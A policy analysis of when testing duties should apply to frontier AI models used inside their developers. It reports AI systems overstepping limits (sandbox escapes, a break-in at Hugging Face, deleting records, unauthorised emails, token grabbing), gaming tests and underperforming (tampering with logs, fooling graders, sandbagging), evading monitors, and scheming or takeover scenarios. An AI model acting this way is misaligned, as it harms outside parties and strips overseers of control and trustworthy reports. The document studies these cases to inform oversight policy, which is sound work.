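# Policy options for testing AI models before and during internal use

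## How a frontier model is built, used inside the company and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they usually use a new one internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. Staff have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Most rules on testing take effect only when a company releases a model to the public, so researchers and legislators have proposed making some duties apply earlier. A company might have to test during training or before internal use, report on its internal models, allow outside examiners, or get approval before going further.

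The effect of such a duty would depend on when it applied in a model's path from raw data to public product. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because the company has published dates and test results for most of that path. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April for selected partners only. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone.

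### Training and checkpoints

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of it. Mythos Preview was pretrained on a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities, tests and known faults. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably act as an assistant until it has gone through post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in practice environments, such as repairing a program, and a grader rewards success.

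At this point, mainly the people who train and test the model work with it. It acts in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that should be unable to reach the company's other systems.

Throughout training, the company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots). Testers can examine a checkpoint while training continues, and engineers can return to it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such return in February 2026. Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint from before the problem appeared, and changed the practice environments.

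Tests at this stage are mostly automated. Anthropic ran capability tests on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to summarise several hundred thousand of the new model's training transcripts. Researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts, and found that the model occasionally got round network restrictions to download material that let it take a shortcut on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Although these rates are small, they show that sandboxes can fail and that a company can learn a good deal about how a model behaves before anyone uses it for real work.

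### Helpful-only versions

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to answer a question about growing a virus, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered. Companies therefore train a helpful-only model, a version meant to comply with requests that the public version would refuse.

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for its most labour-intensive biology tests. Some were red-teaming exercises, in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and others were uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task when they have the model. Because these tests take a long time, Anthropic used a helpful-only version from an earlier checkpoint and relied on automated scores to judge that its relevant abilities matched those of the final model. For the automated biology tests, it reported the highest score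 any version reached, as an estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

So the model that experts test is often not quite the one that customers get, and how closely the two match is partly a matter of judgment. For the successor model in June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that the company did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final one, though it expected them to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, so even tests of that version may miss some ability.

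Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that insiders may use helpful-only models, which substantially increases the potential for misuse. Who inside the company can use these models, and for what, is therefore a separate question from who can use the ordinary internal model.

### First use inside the company

Anthropic let staff use checkpoints of earlier models as soon as tests run during training suggested they were ready. Mythos Preview showed such strong signs of unusual ability that the company first reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours, while only a small group had access. It then opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February.

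Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how staff used the model for research and development, model training, security and building safeguards, sometimes with frequent human check-ins and sometimes without. Much of the time it worked as an autonomous agent, carrying out tasks by itself using the company's computing resources. Some of these tasks would have taken a human specialist hours or days. The model did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can enter which system. But Anthropic conceded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, and that limits on permissions alone could not rule out any of them.

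Anthropic's internal safeguards differed from those customers encounter. A public chatbot mainly needs protection against malicious users, but inside the company the concern is also what the model itself might do with its access. Anthropic relied heavily on automated monitoring that reviewed the model's work after the fact. It added sandboxes or blocking filters for some uses, and staff reviewed code.

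*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) outlined this situation a year earlier. According to the paper, an internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from its public counterpart, and certain people or other AI systems may have privileged access to it. The company may also use it for its most valuable work, which for an AI company is AI research automation, the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produce later models. The paper reserves the term "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use, but statutes define the boundary differently.

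Anthropic's staff began using early versions of the model before training was finished. The company adjusted the training several times in response to what it saw, including a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving those early versions. Internal use was therefore partly ordinary work and partly a long test. This complicates any rule that would require a company to test "the model" before using it, because the version staff start with in week one may differ a good deal from the one they have in week six.

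### Limited outside access

The next people to use a model are usually selected outsiders, who may be testers or pilot users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to study its risks in hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pilot users also received early versions before the public announcement on 7 April.

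On that day Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, a programme that gave organisations maintaining important software access to the model for cybersecurity work only. The first group had roughly 50 partners, and on 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company made this decision separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which did not require it to hold the model back.

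Outsiders at this stage may work with weaker safeguards than the public ever will. Anthropic gives cyber testers and some early partners models with reduced filters, because filters that block hacking would also block testing and defensive work. In October 2026, the company made limited access a standing arrangement, with three tiers for security professionals who qualify.

### Public release

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release. On 9 June it launched a new model in two configurations with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers, which are separate programs that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building rival frontier models. In Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model answers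 instead when a classifier is triggered. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Tests before a public launch usually focus on whether such safeguards hold. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

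That statement appeared three days after the launch. The government had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, apparently because it had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, so a measure taken after a public launch also restricted internal use.

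### How long the internal stage lasts

Anthropic began wide internal use of Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. This figure is fairly reliable because Anthropic has published both dates. Anthropic was not the only one with the model throughout that period, because pilot users had it too. The 105 days from 24 February to 9 June do not measure how long Fable 5 was used internally, because Fable 5 is a different model.

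Comparisons with other companies are less exact. Delaney and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report, say that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in March 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025. Delaney and colleagues treat the difference between these figures as a sign that the internal period has shortened, though they acknowledge in a footnote that testing inside OpenAI may have gone on for longer than three weeks. The comparison is unreliable because an outside tester's access can begin long after staff have started using a model. Measuring the internal period requires the date on which staff first used the model, which companies often do not publish.

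### What the tests measure

Developers run hundreds of different tests, but most of them ask about a model's abilities, its conduct, or the barriers around it.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. They supply tools, improve their prompts or train the model further, because a strong model will seem weak if they make little effort. In one exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise illustrates what capability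 tests measure, but it is at most weak evidence of how much time the model saves, because there were only six pairs, none of which worked without the model.

An alignment test measures how a model tends to behave, especially whether it acts against the wishes of its developers or users when it has the chance. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview by having one AI model run it through 2,300 simulated sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios, while another scored its behaviour for traits such as deception. The weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Measurements of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that it considered the possibility that it was being tested, without writing it down, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of tests.

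A model that behaves well on average can still pose a serious risk. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people give it harder work with less supervision.

A safeguard test checks whether a determined person can get past the protections around a model. Testers of Fable 5 looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting many kinds of help that the protections are meant to block. Anthropic reported that nobody had found one but said that someone eventually would.

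These tests become possible, and go out of date, at different times. A company can test capability and alignment on a checkpoint in the middle of training, but the alignment result may change with further training or when the model moves from simulated tasks to real ones. Safeguards can be tested only once they exist, and a good result for Fable 5's classifiers doesn't show that an employee can safely use a helpful-only version of the same model. A law that requires testing only before public release lets the company decide whether to run any of these tests before its own staff and systems start using the model. The alternatives differ in whether duties apply at a checkpoint, on the first day of internal use, when the first outside partner gets access or at launch, and in whether the company must then test its model, tell someone about it or ask permission to continue.

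## The case that testing before public release comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company can put outsiders at risk by using a powerful model internally, or merely by possessing it. Testing before public release works only to the extent that the danger begins when customers get the model. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where developers must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result.

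The argument depends on four claims:

1. Companies use their most capable models internally before the public can use them.
2. That use can harm people outside the company.
3. A test that takes place later cannot prevent the harm.
4. An earlier test would reveal the danger in time, and someone could and would act on the result.

If claims 1 to 3 are true, testing before public release comes too late to prevent some harms. That is a reason for companies to test earlier only if an early test would work, and the evidence for that is mixed. METR still considers pre-release testing probably necessary, and objects only to relying on it alone.

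### Which models stay inside the company

Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research in April 2025, predicted that the most advanced systems would first exist inside the companies that build them, and that some would only ever be used there. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers one such model, Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

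How much stronger Model 2 is than Mythos 5 depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Almost by definition, companies have their best models before the public does. The size of that lead, how long it lasts and what the model is good at matter more. Model 2's lead was clearest in building AI.

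### How an internal model could harm outsiders

Someone could steal the model's weights, train away its safety behaviour and use it without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that this risk is hard to reverse. A company that stops using a model ends the risk from its use, but somebody can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

In their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues consider outside hackers only when they work with an insider. They reason that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one already on sale, and may be harder. This is a fair point about difficulty, but a more capable model is also more worth stealing. Delaney and colleagues themselves warn that a wider gap between internal and public models would make the internal ones more attractive targets.

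METR concedes that testing before release does little to prevent theft. Testing earlier would not do much more, because preventing theft requires security measures. Earlier tests could show a company how much security a model needs, and METR wanted companies to forecast abilities before training and to avoid building models they could not handle safely. But a law that only required earlier testing would leave the risk of theft about the same.

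An employee could also misuse a model. Delaney and colleagues list biological weapons and large cyberattacks among the possible results. METR adds the political worry that a few people could decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. In a scenario described by Stix and colleagues, a company's models improve themselves through better software alone, so there is no burst of data-centre building to alert outsiders. A small group gains enough economic and technical power to threaten an elected government. The scenario is a projection that assumes models can do most AI research without people.

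So far, a weak safeguard against insiders has come to light, but no case of insider misuse. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A malicious contractor could have exploited this gap, though the gap is not evidence that anyone did.

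A model could also do harm that no person intended. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or manipulate people into helping it. METR notes that some of this could happen during training, before staff begin to use the model. Sabotage of research is especially worrying because it could affect later models. Delaney and colleagues explain that a model may help produce the training data, practice environments or grading software for its successor. If it corrupted them, the damage could compound from one generation to the next. Anthropic's August risk report considers eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe, four of which involve undermining safety research or tampering with the code or data behind future models.

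Stix and colleagues describe how a model might come to do this. A company gives it the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so staff give it more computing power and less supervision. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Each time it gets around one of these obstacles and succeeds at its task, the success reinforces the behaviour, until evading oversight and gathering resources become habits. Stix and colleagues call this scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.

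Faster progress would make scheming harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and suppose that automated research raises this to a factor of nine. Progress that now takes a year would then take six months, since 9^½ = 3. The factor of nine is an illustrative assumption, but if something like it came true, staff might have half as long to test each model before using it to build the next.

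### What companies have disclosed

No company has reported anything on the scale of these scenarios. Companies have disclosed smaller incidents, some during everyday work and others during tests.

When Anthropic piloted Claude Opus 4.6 internally for everyday work, the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which work like passwords. It also sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks "in some rare instances", according to passages of Anthropic's report that NDTV quoted. Anthropic's sabotage report on the model (2026) rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a secondhand account on the blog rud.is, describes another incident in which agents that nobody was monitoring deleted many computing jobs, and staff noticed only because of the damage.

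OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped at the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. On another task, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly explained that it was doing so.

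OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI has not said how often the model misbehaved, so it is unclear whether these failures were rare or common.

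The incidents that did the most damage to outsiders happened during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype with the usual cyber safeguards turned off. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

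Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), and some worked together for days on ways to fool the test's scoring system, including trying to tamper with logs.

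Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic's alignment assessment of the incidents (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.

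Such events were rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in six test runs, or about four runs per 100,000 transcripts. The fourth incident came from a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. All the runs were tests in which the model had instructions to hack something, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary office work, where Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely.

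These incidents show that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company. They are much weaker evidence for the scenarios in which a model pursues hidden goals of its own. Anthropic found that its models never departed from the exercises they were trying to solve. OpenAI likewise attributes the Hugging Face attack to models trying to solve the test. None of the incidents involved a model sabotaging its successor.

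The evidence on deliberate sabotage comes from simulations. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3%, while the newer Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview also frequently tried to disguise what it was doing. Anthropic has tested other companies' models similarly, using a fictional research project at an AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cautions that researchers deliberately build such situations to find out what might happen. The results show that a model is capable of sabotage under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in practice.

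Mowshowitz argues that looking for deliberate sabotage is too narrow. OpenAI did part of its prototype's training while earlier agents were leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet without permission. In his view, this accidentally corrupted the training process, and the consequences could be as bad as if a model had done it on purpose.

### What a later test can prevent

A test before public release cannot prevent a break-in that happens earlier, during internal use. Some models never face a release test because the company keeps them for its own use. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, and according to OpenAI's updates on the incident (2026), it deactivated and encrypted the model afterwards. A duty that starts with public release would not have applied to that model and would not apply to Anthropic's Model 2.

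A later test can still be useful. If one model planted a flaw in another's training data, testers might find the flaw before the second model was released. But they would be looking for something the first model had tried to hide, and staff might already have used the second model to start work on a third.

Companies already do some "pre-release" testing during development. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in tests that it regularly runs before release, and one involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. The objection therefore applies most strongly to rules that let companies leave testing until just before launch.

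### Whether an earlier test would help

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their models extensively but missed problems, and running the same tests six weeks sooner would not have caught them. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the failures it saw in internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

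Testers can learn from such failures. OpenAI found that when it improved its models' results on tests derived from real incidents, the models also behaved more safely in actual use. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would have done to a real target. The UK AI Security Institute has tried to reduce this problem with a tool that makes a test look more like a coding agent's normal work inside an AI company.

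The best of these tests came from incidents, so a company can learn only so much before anyone uses a model. OpenAI concluded that it should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause. Mowshowitz agrees that monitored pilot use is valuable, but in his reply to OpenAI's account he objects that the company mostly got better at catching the model's attempts to get round restrictions. The model was still inclined to try, and a more capable one might find ways round them that the monitor misses.

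A warning helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several warnings that did not prevent a break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity that responders traced to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. It accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

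Anthropic was slower to find its own incidents. It began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted in a letter that, by the company's account, the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found the fourth incident, which dated from January, so the longest delay was about seven months.

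Companies do sometimes act on what they find. OpenAI withdrew a model that its staff were using, and Anthropic has discarded several days of training to remove a fault. Early testing could therefore help, but only if someone has the authority to stop work and is willing to use it.

Another difficulty is that the tests themselves caused the most serious known harm. Developers turn safeguards off to test hacking ability, and an early checkpoint may also have had less training in good behaviour. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A rule that required earlier testing without better isolation and monitoring could create more opportunities for such accidents. METR's original recommendations address part of this problem, because they combine dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use with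 stronger security, internal monitoring, disclosure and protection for whistleblowers.

### How much risk internal use adds

A company can't show that any use of a powerful model is completely safe, so a rule needs some standard of acceptable risk. Delaney and colleagues propose marginal risk, meaning the risk that internal use adds beyond what publicly available models and other tools already make possible. A developer would have to argue that this added risk is not meaningful.

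This weakens the case for testing every internal model. If anyone can already get certain biological advice from a public chatbot, an employee who gets the same advice from an internal one adds little to the danger. Delaney and colleagues would therefore concentrate on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has already released. A system might qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with an unusual method, such as one that leads it to reason in something other than human language.

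A comparison of internal and public models should consider safeguards and access as well as capability. An employee with an unfiltered version of Fable 5 could do more harm than a customer whose requests go through its classifiers. An internal agent might also be able to edit the code that trains Anthropic's next model, which a customer cannot do. That access would add a risk of sabotage even if the agent were no more capable than the public version. Delaney and colleagues recognise that expanded access partly distinguishes internal use, but they do not include it in their examples of what should bring a system into scope. They also say that a minor change, such as adding a single tool, should not count on its own. That seems too lenient if the tool gives a model control over training.

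The choice of baseline also matters. The general standard compares an internal model with everything publicly available, while the rule for deciding which systems to report on compares it with the developer's own releases. A company behind its rivals could build a model much more capable than its own products but little better than what its rivals already sell. The company would have to report on that model, but under the general standard it could easily argue that the added risk was small. For a leading company, the added risk depends on how far its internal models are ahead of public ones, so some critics fear that rules delaying public release could backfire by widening that gap.

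If every company compares its new model with the strongest one on the market, each model can seem to add little risk even as total risk keeps growing. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's August report for assessing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

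## What counts as internal use and when legal duties begin

A law that requires testing before internal use has to define internal use and specify when it starts. Researchers disagree about the definition, mainly over whether a model still counts once the public can use it too. Legislators have left the starting point vague.

### Two definitions

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research say a company deploys a system internally when it makes the system available only to itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the same definition but adds that a tool is in development while engineers are still building it, and becomes an internal deployment only when it does real work for the company.

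In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model by the "privileged tasks" it performs, dropping the requirement that only the developer has access. These tasks are AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. They argue that governments and the public want to know how much autonomy a model has inside the company and what controls are in place, and that the answers matter just as much if customers can use the same model. They would call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models" and treat them as a related but separate problem, because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what such a model could do if stolen.

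Which of Anthropic's models count as internal deployments depends on the definition. On a strict reading of Apollo's, Mythos Preview stopped counting when the first pilot user got access, although Anthropic's staff kept using it. Fable 5 has not counted since its public launch, even if it writes code for training the next model. Charnock and colleagues' definition includes both models for as long as they do privileged work. Both definitions include Model 2 if staff use it for research. Some versions of the narrower definition are slightly looser. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that allows access by a few outside experts.

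The task-based definition also has a gap. Kwon and Casper imagine a company using a powerful model to study its users' emotional responses and social connections to make its product more engaging. That use is high-stakes, but it isn't on the list of privileged tasks, and neither is planning business strategy. Charnock and colleagues reply that a model available only to its developer will very likely do privileged work as well. This is plausible for a company's best general model, but less so for a version trained to analyse customers. Apollo's definition would include that version, but it would also include a harmless internal chatbot that answers questions about holiday leave.

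Neither definition clearly covers a model that is only being tested or stored. This is a serious omission, because someone can steal a stored model, and the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 all happened during tests.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

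Under both laws, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other programs. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model by the time it deploys it. Under this definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview when Project Glasswing's partners began using it to secure their software, even though the public had no access. Giving the model to government testers did not count as deployment. Whether the pilot users' access counted depends on why Anthropic gave it to them. Neither law defines "third party", so it is also unclear whether a contractor or a sister company counts as one.

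These laws never count use by a company's own staff as deployment. They cover it through the safety framework that each large developer must publish and follow. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes this to mean that before extensive internal use, the framework must explain what assessments and safeguards the company has and why it thinks they are adequate. The wording of the law is looser. It requires the company to describe how it makes the decision, but does not name any test that the company must run.

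Kwon and Casper object that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how far the company relies on its output. Anthropic's decision to open Mythos Preview to wide internal use would probably qualify on any of these measures. The 24-hour review by a small group just before that decision probably would not. It is unclear whether one team running thousands of agents for a month would qualify.

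"Extensively" applies only to that one decision, so the gap is narrower than it first appears. Another clause requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from any amount of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The duty to send the state regular summaries of such assessments is also not limited to extensive use. A company therefore cannot avoid these duties by arguing that its staff use a model only lightly. Releasing the model does not remove the duties either, because the clauses cover internal use of all the developer's frontier models. In this respect the laws are closer to Charnock and colleagues' definition than to Apollo's. The laws are broader than both in one respect, because their definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing or storing a model.

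A more serious weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A company could define extensive use as use by more than half its staff, and the state would then hold it to that standard. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. But a company can easily follow a lax definition. New York may have firmer grounds than California for rejecting a vague definition, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California asks only how the developer "approaches" it.

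New York could also settle the meaning of "extensively" more easily than California, because the office that administers the RAISE Act may adopt rules to implement it. The annual review that California's Department of Technology must begin by January 2027 covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Even these definitions are unsettled in practice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

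The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which Kwon and Casper consider a significant restriction. The act does not make clear whether a model that runs on servers in Texas is "operating" in New York when staff in Manhattan use it. The status of unfinished models is also unclear under both laws. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If an early checkpoint is still below the threshold when staff start to use it, a company could argue that it is not yet a frontier model.

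A federal bill shows the risk of relying on the word "deploy" alone. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who did not comply would be prohibited from deploying their systems. Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that used its model only internally could therefore ignore the request, and the prohibition would not affect it.

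### The European Union

The EU AI Act does not state whether it covers internal deployment, so the answer depends on how regulators and courts interpret definitions written mainly for products. Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo paper, argues in detail that the act generally applies, but still calls this an open question.

The act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, a category that includes frontier models. A system is a model together with the parts that let it act, such as an interface, tools and permissions. Systems are easier to bring within the act because it applies to a company that puts a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying the system for the company's "own use in the Union". Pistillo concludes that a company, even an American one, puts an internal system into service by making it available to its staff in the EU.

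The act could apply to internal use in two other ways. It covers anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, which could include a foreign company's European staff. It also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. On Pistillo's reading, the act could therefore apply if an American company ran an internal research system in California and sent the results to colleagues in Paris.

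Models are harder, because the act applies to a general-purpose model only when its developer places it "on the market". A model that never leaves the company does not seem to qualify. Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. It provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. The argument then runs as follows:

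1. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools and permissions.
2. Adding them makes the model part of a system.
3. The company puts the system into service when its staff in the EU start using it.
4. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as being on the market, so the rules for general-purpose models apply.

For example, Google has used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built around Gemini models, to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the models underlying AlphaEvolve.

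The main difficulty is another sentence in Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It exempts a developer's own model from the rules for models when the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company could argue that its research tools meet both conditions. The argument would be weak for an agent that writes much of the code behind a commercial model, because the product could hardly exist in its current form without that work. It would be stronger for a model that only explores ideas the company may never use.

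Pistillo also considers reading "on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support, since they list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. But Pistillo doubts that this is the phrase's natural meaning, and notes that it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. An argument from the act's purpose is more appealing. If internal general-purpose models were exempt, the act would cover weaker, specialised systems inside a company but not the most capable models. That would be strange, although Pistillo concedes that it might fit the lighter duties the act places on general-purpose models.

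Even if the act generally covers internal use, it has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo takes this to mean before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, the act would start to apply on the first day of internal use.

It is unclear how this would work when use and development overlap. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview for real work while the company was still training it. On Pistillo's reading, an early version that staff can use for their work is probably already in service. But the company could reply that it was still developing the model, and say the same of each new checkpoint. The act's definition of a general-purpose model might support that reply, because it excludes models used for research, development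 or prototyping before they reach the market.

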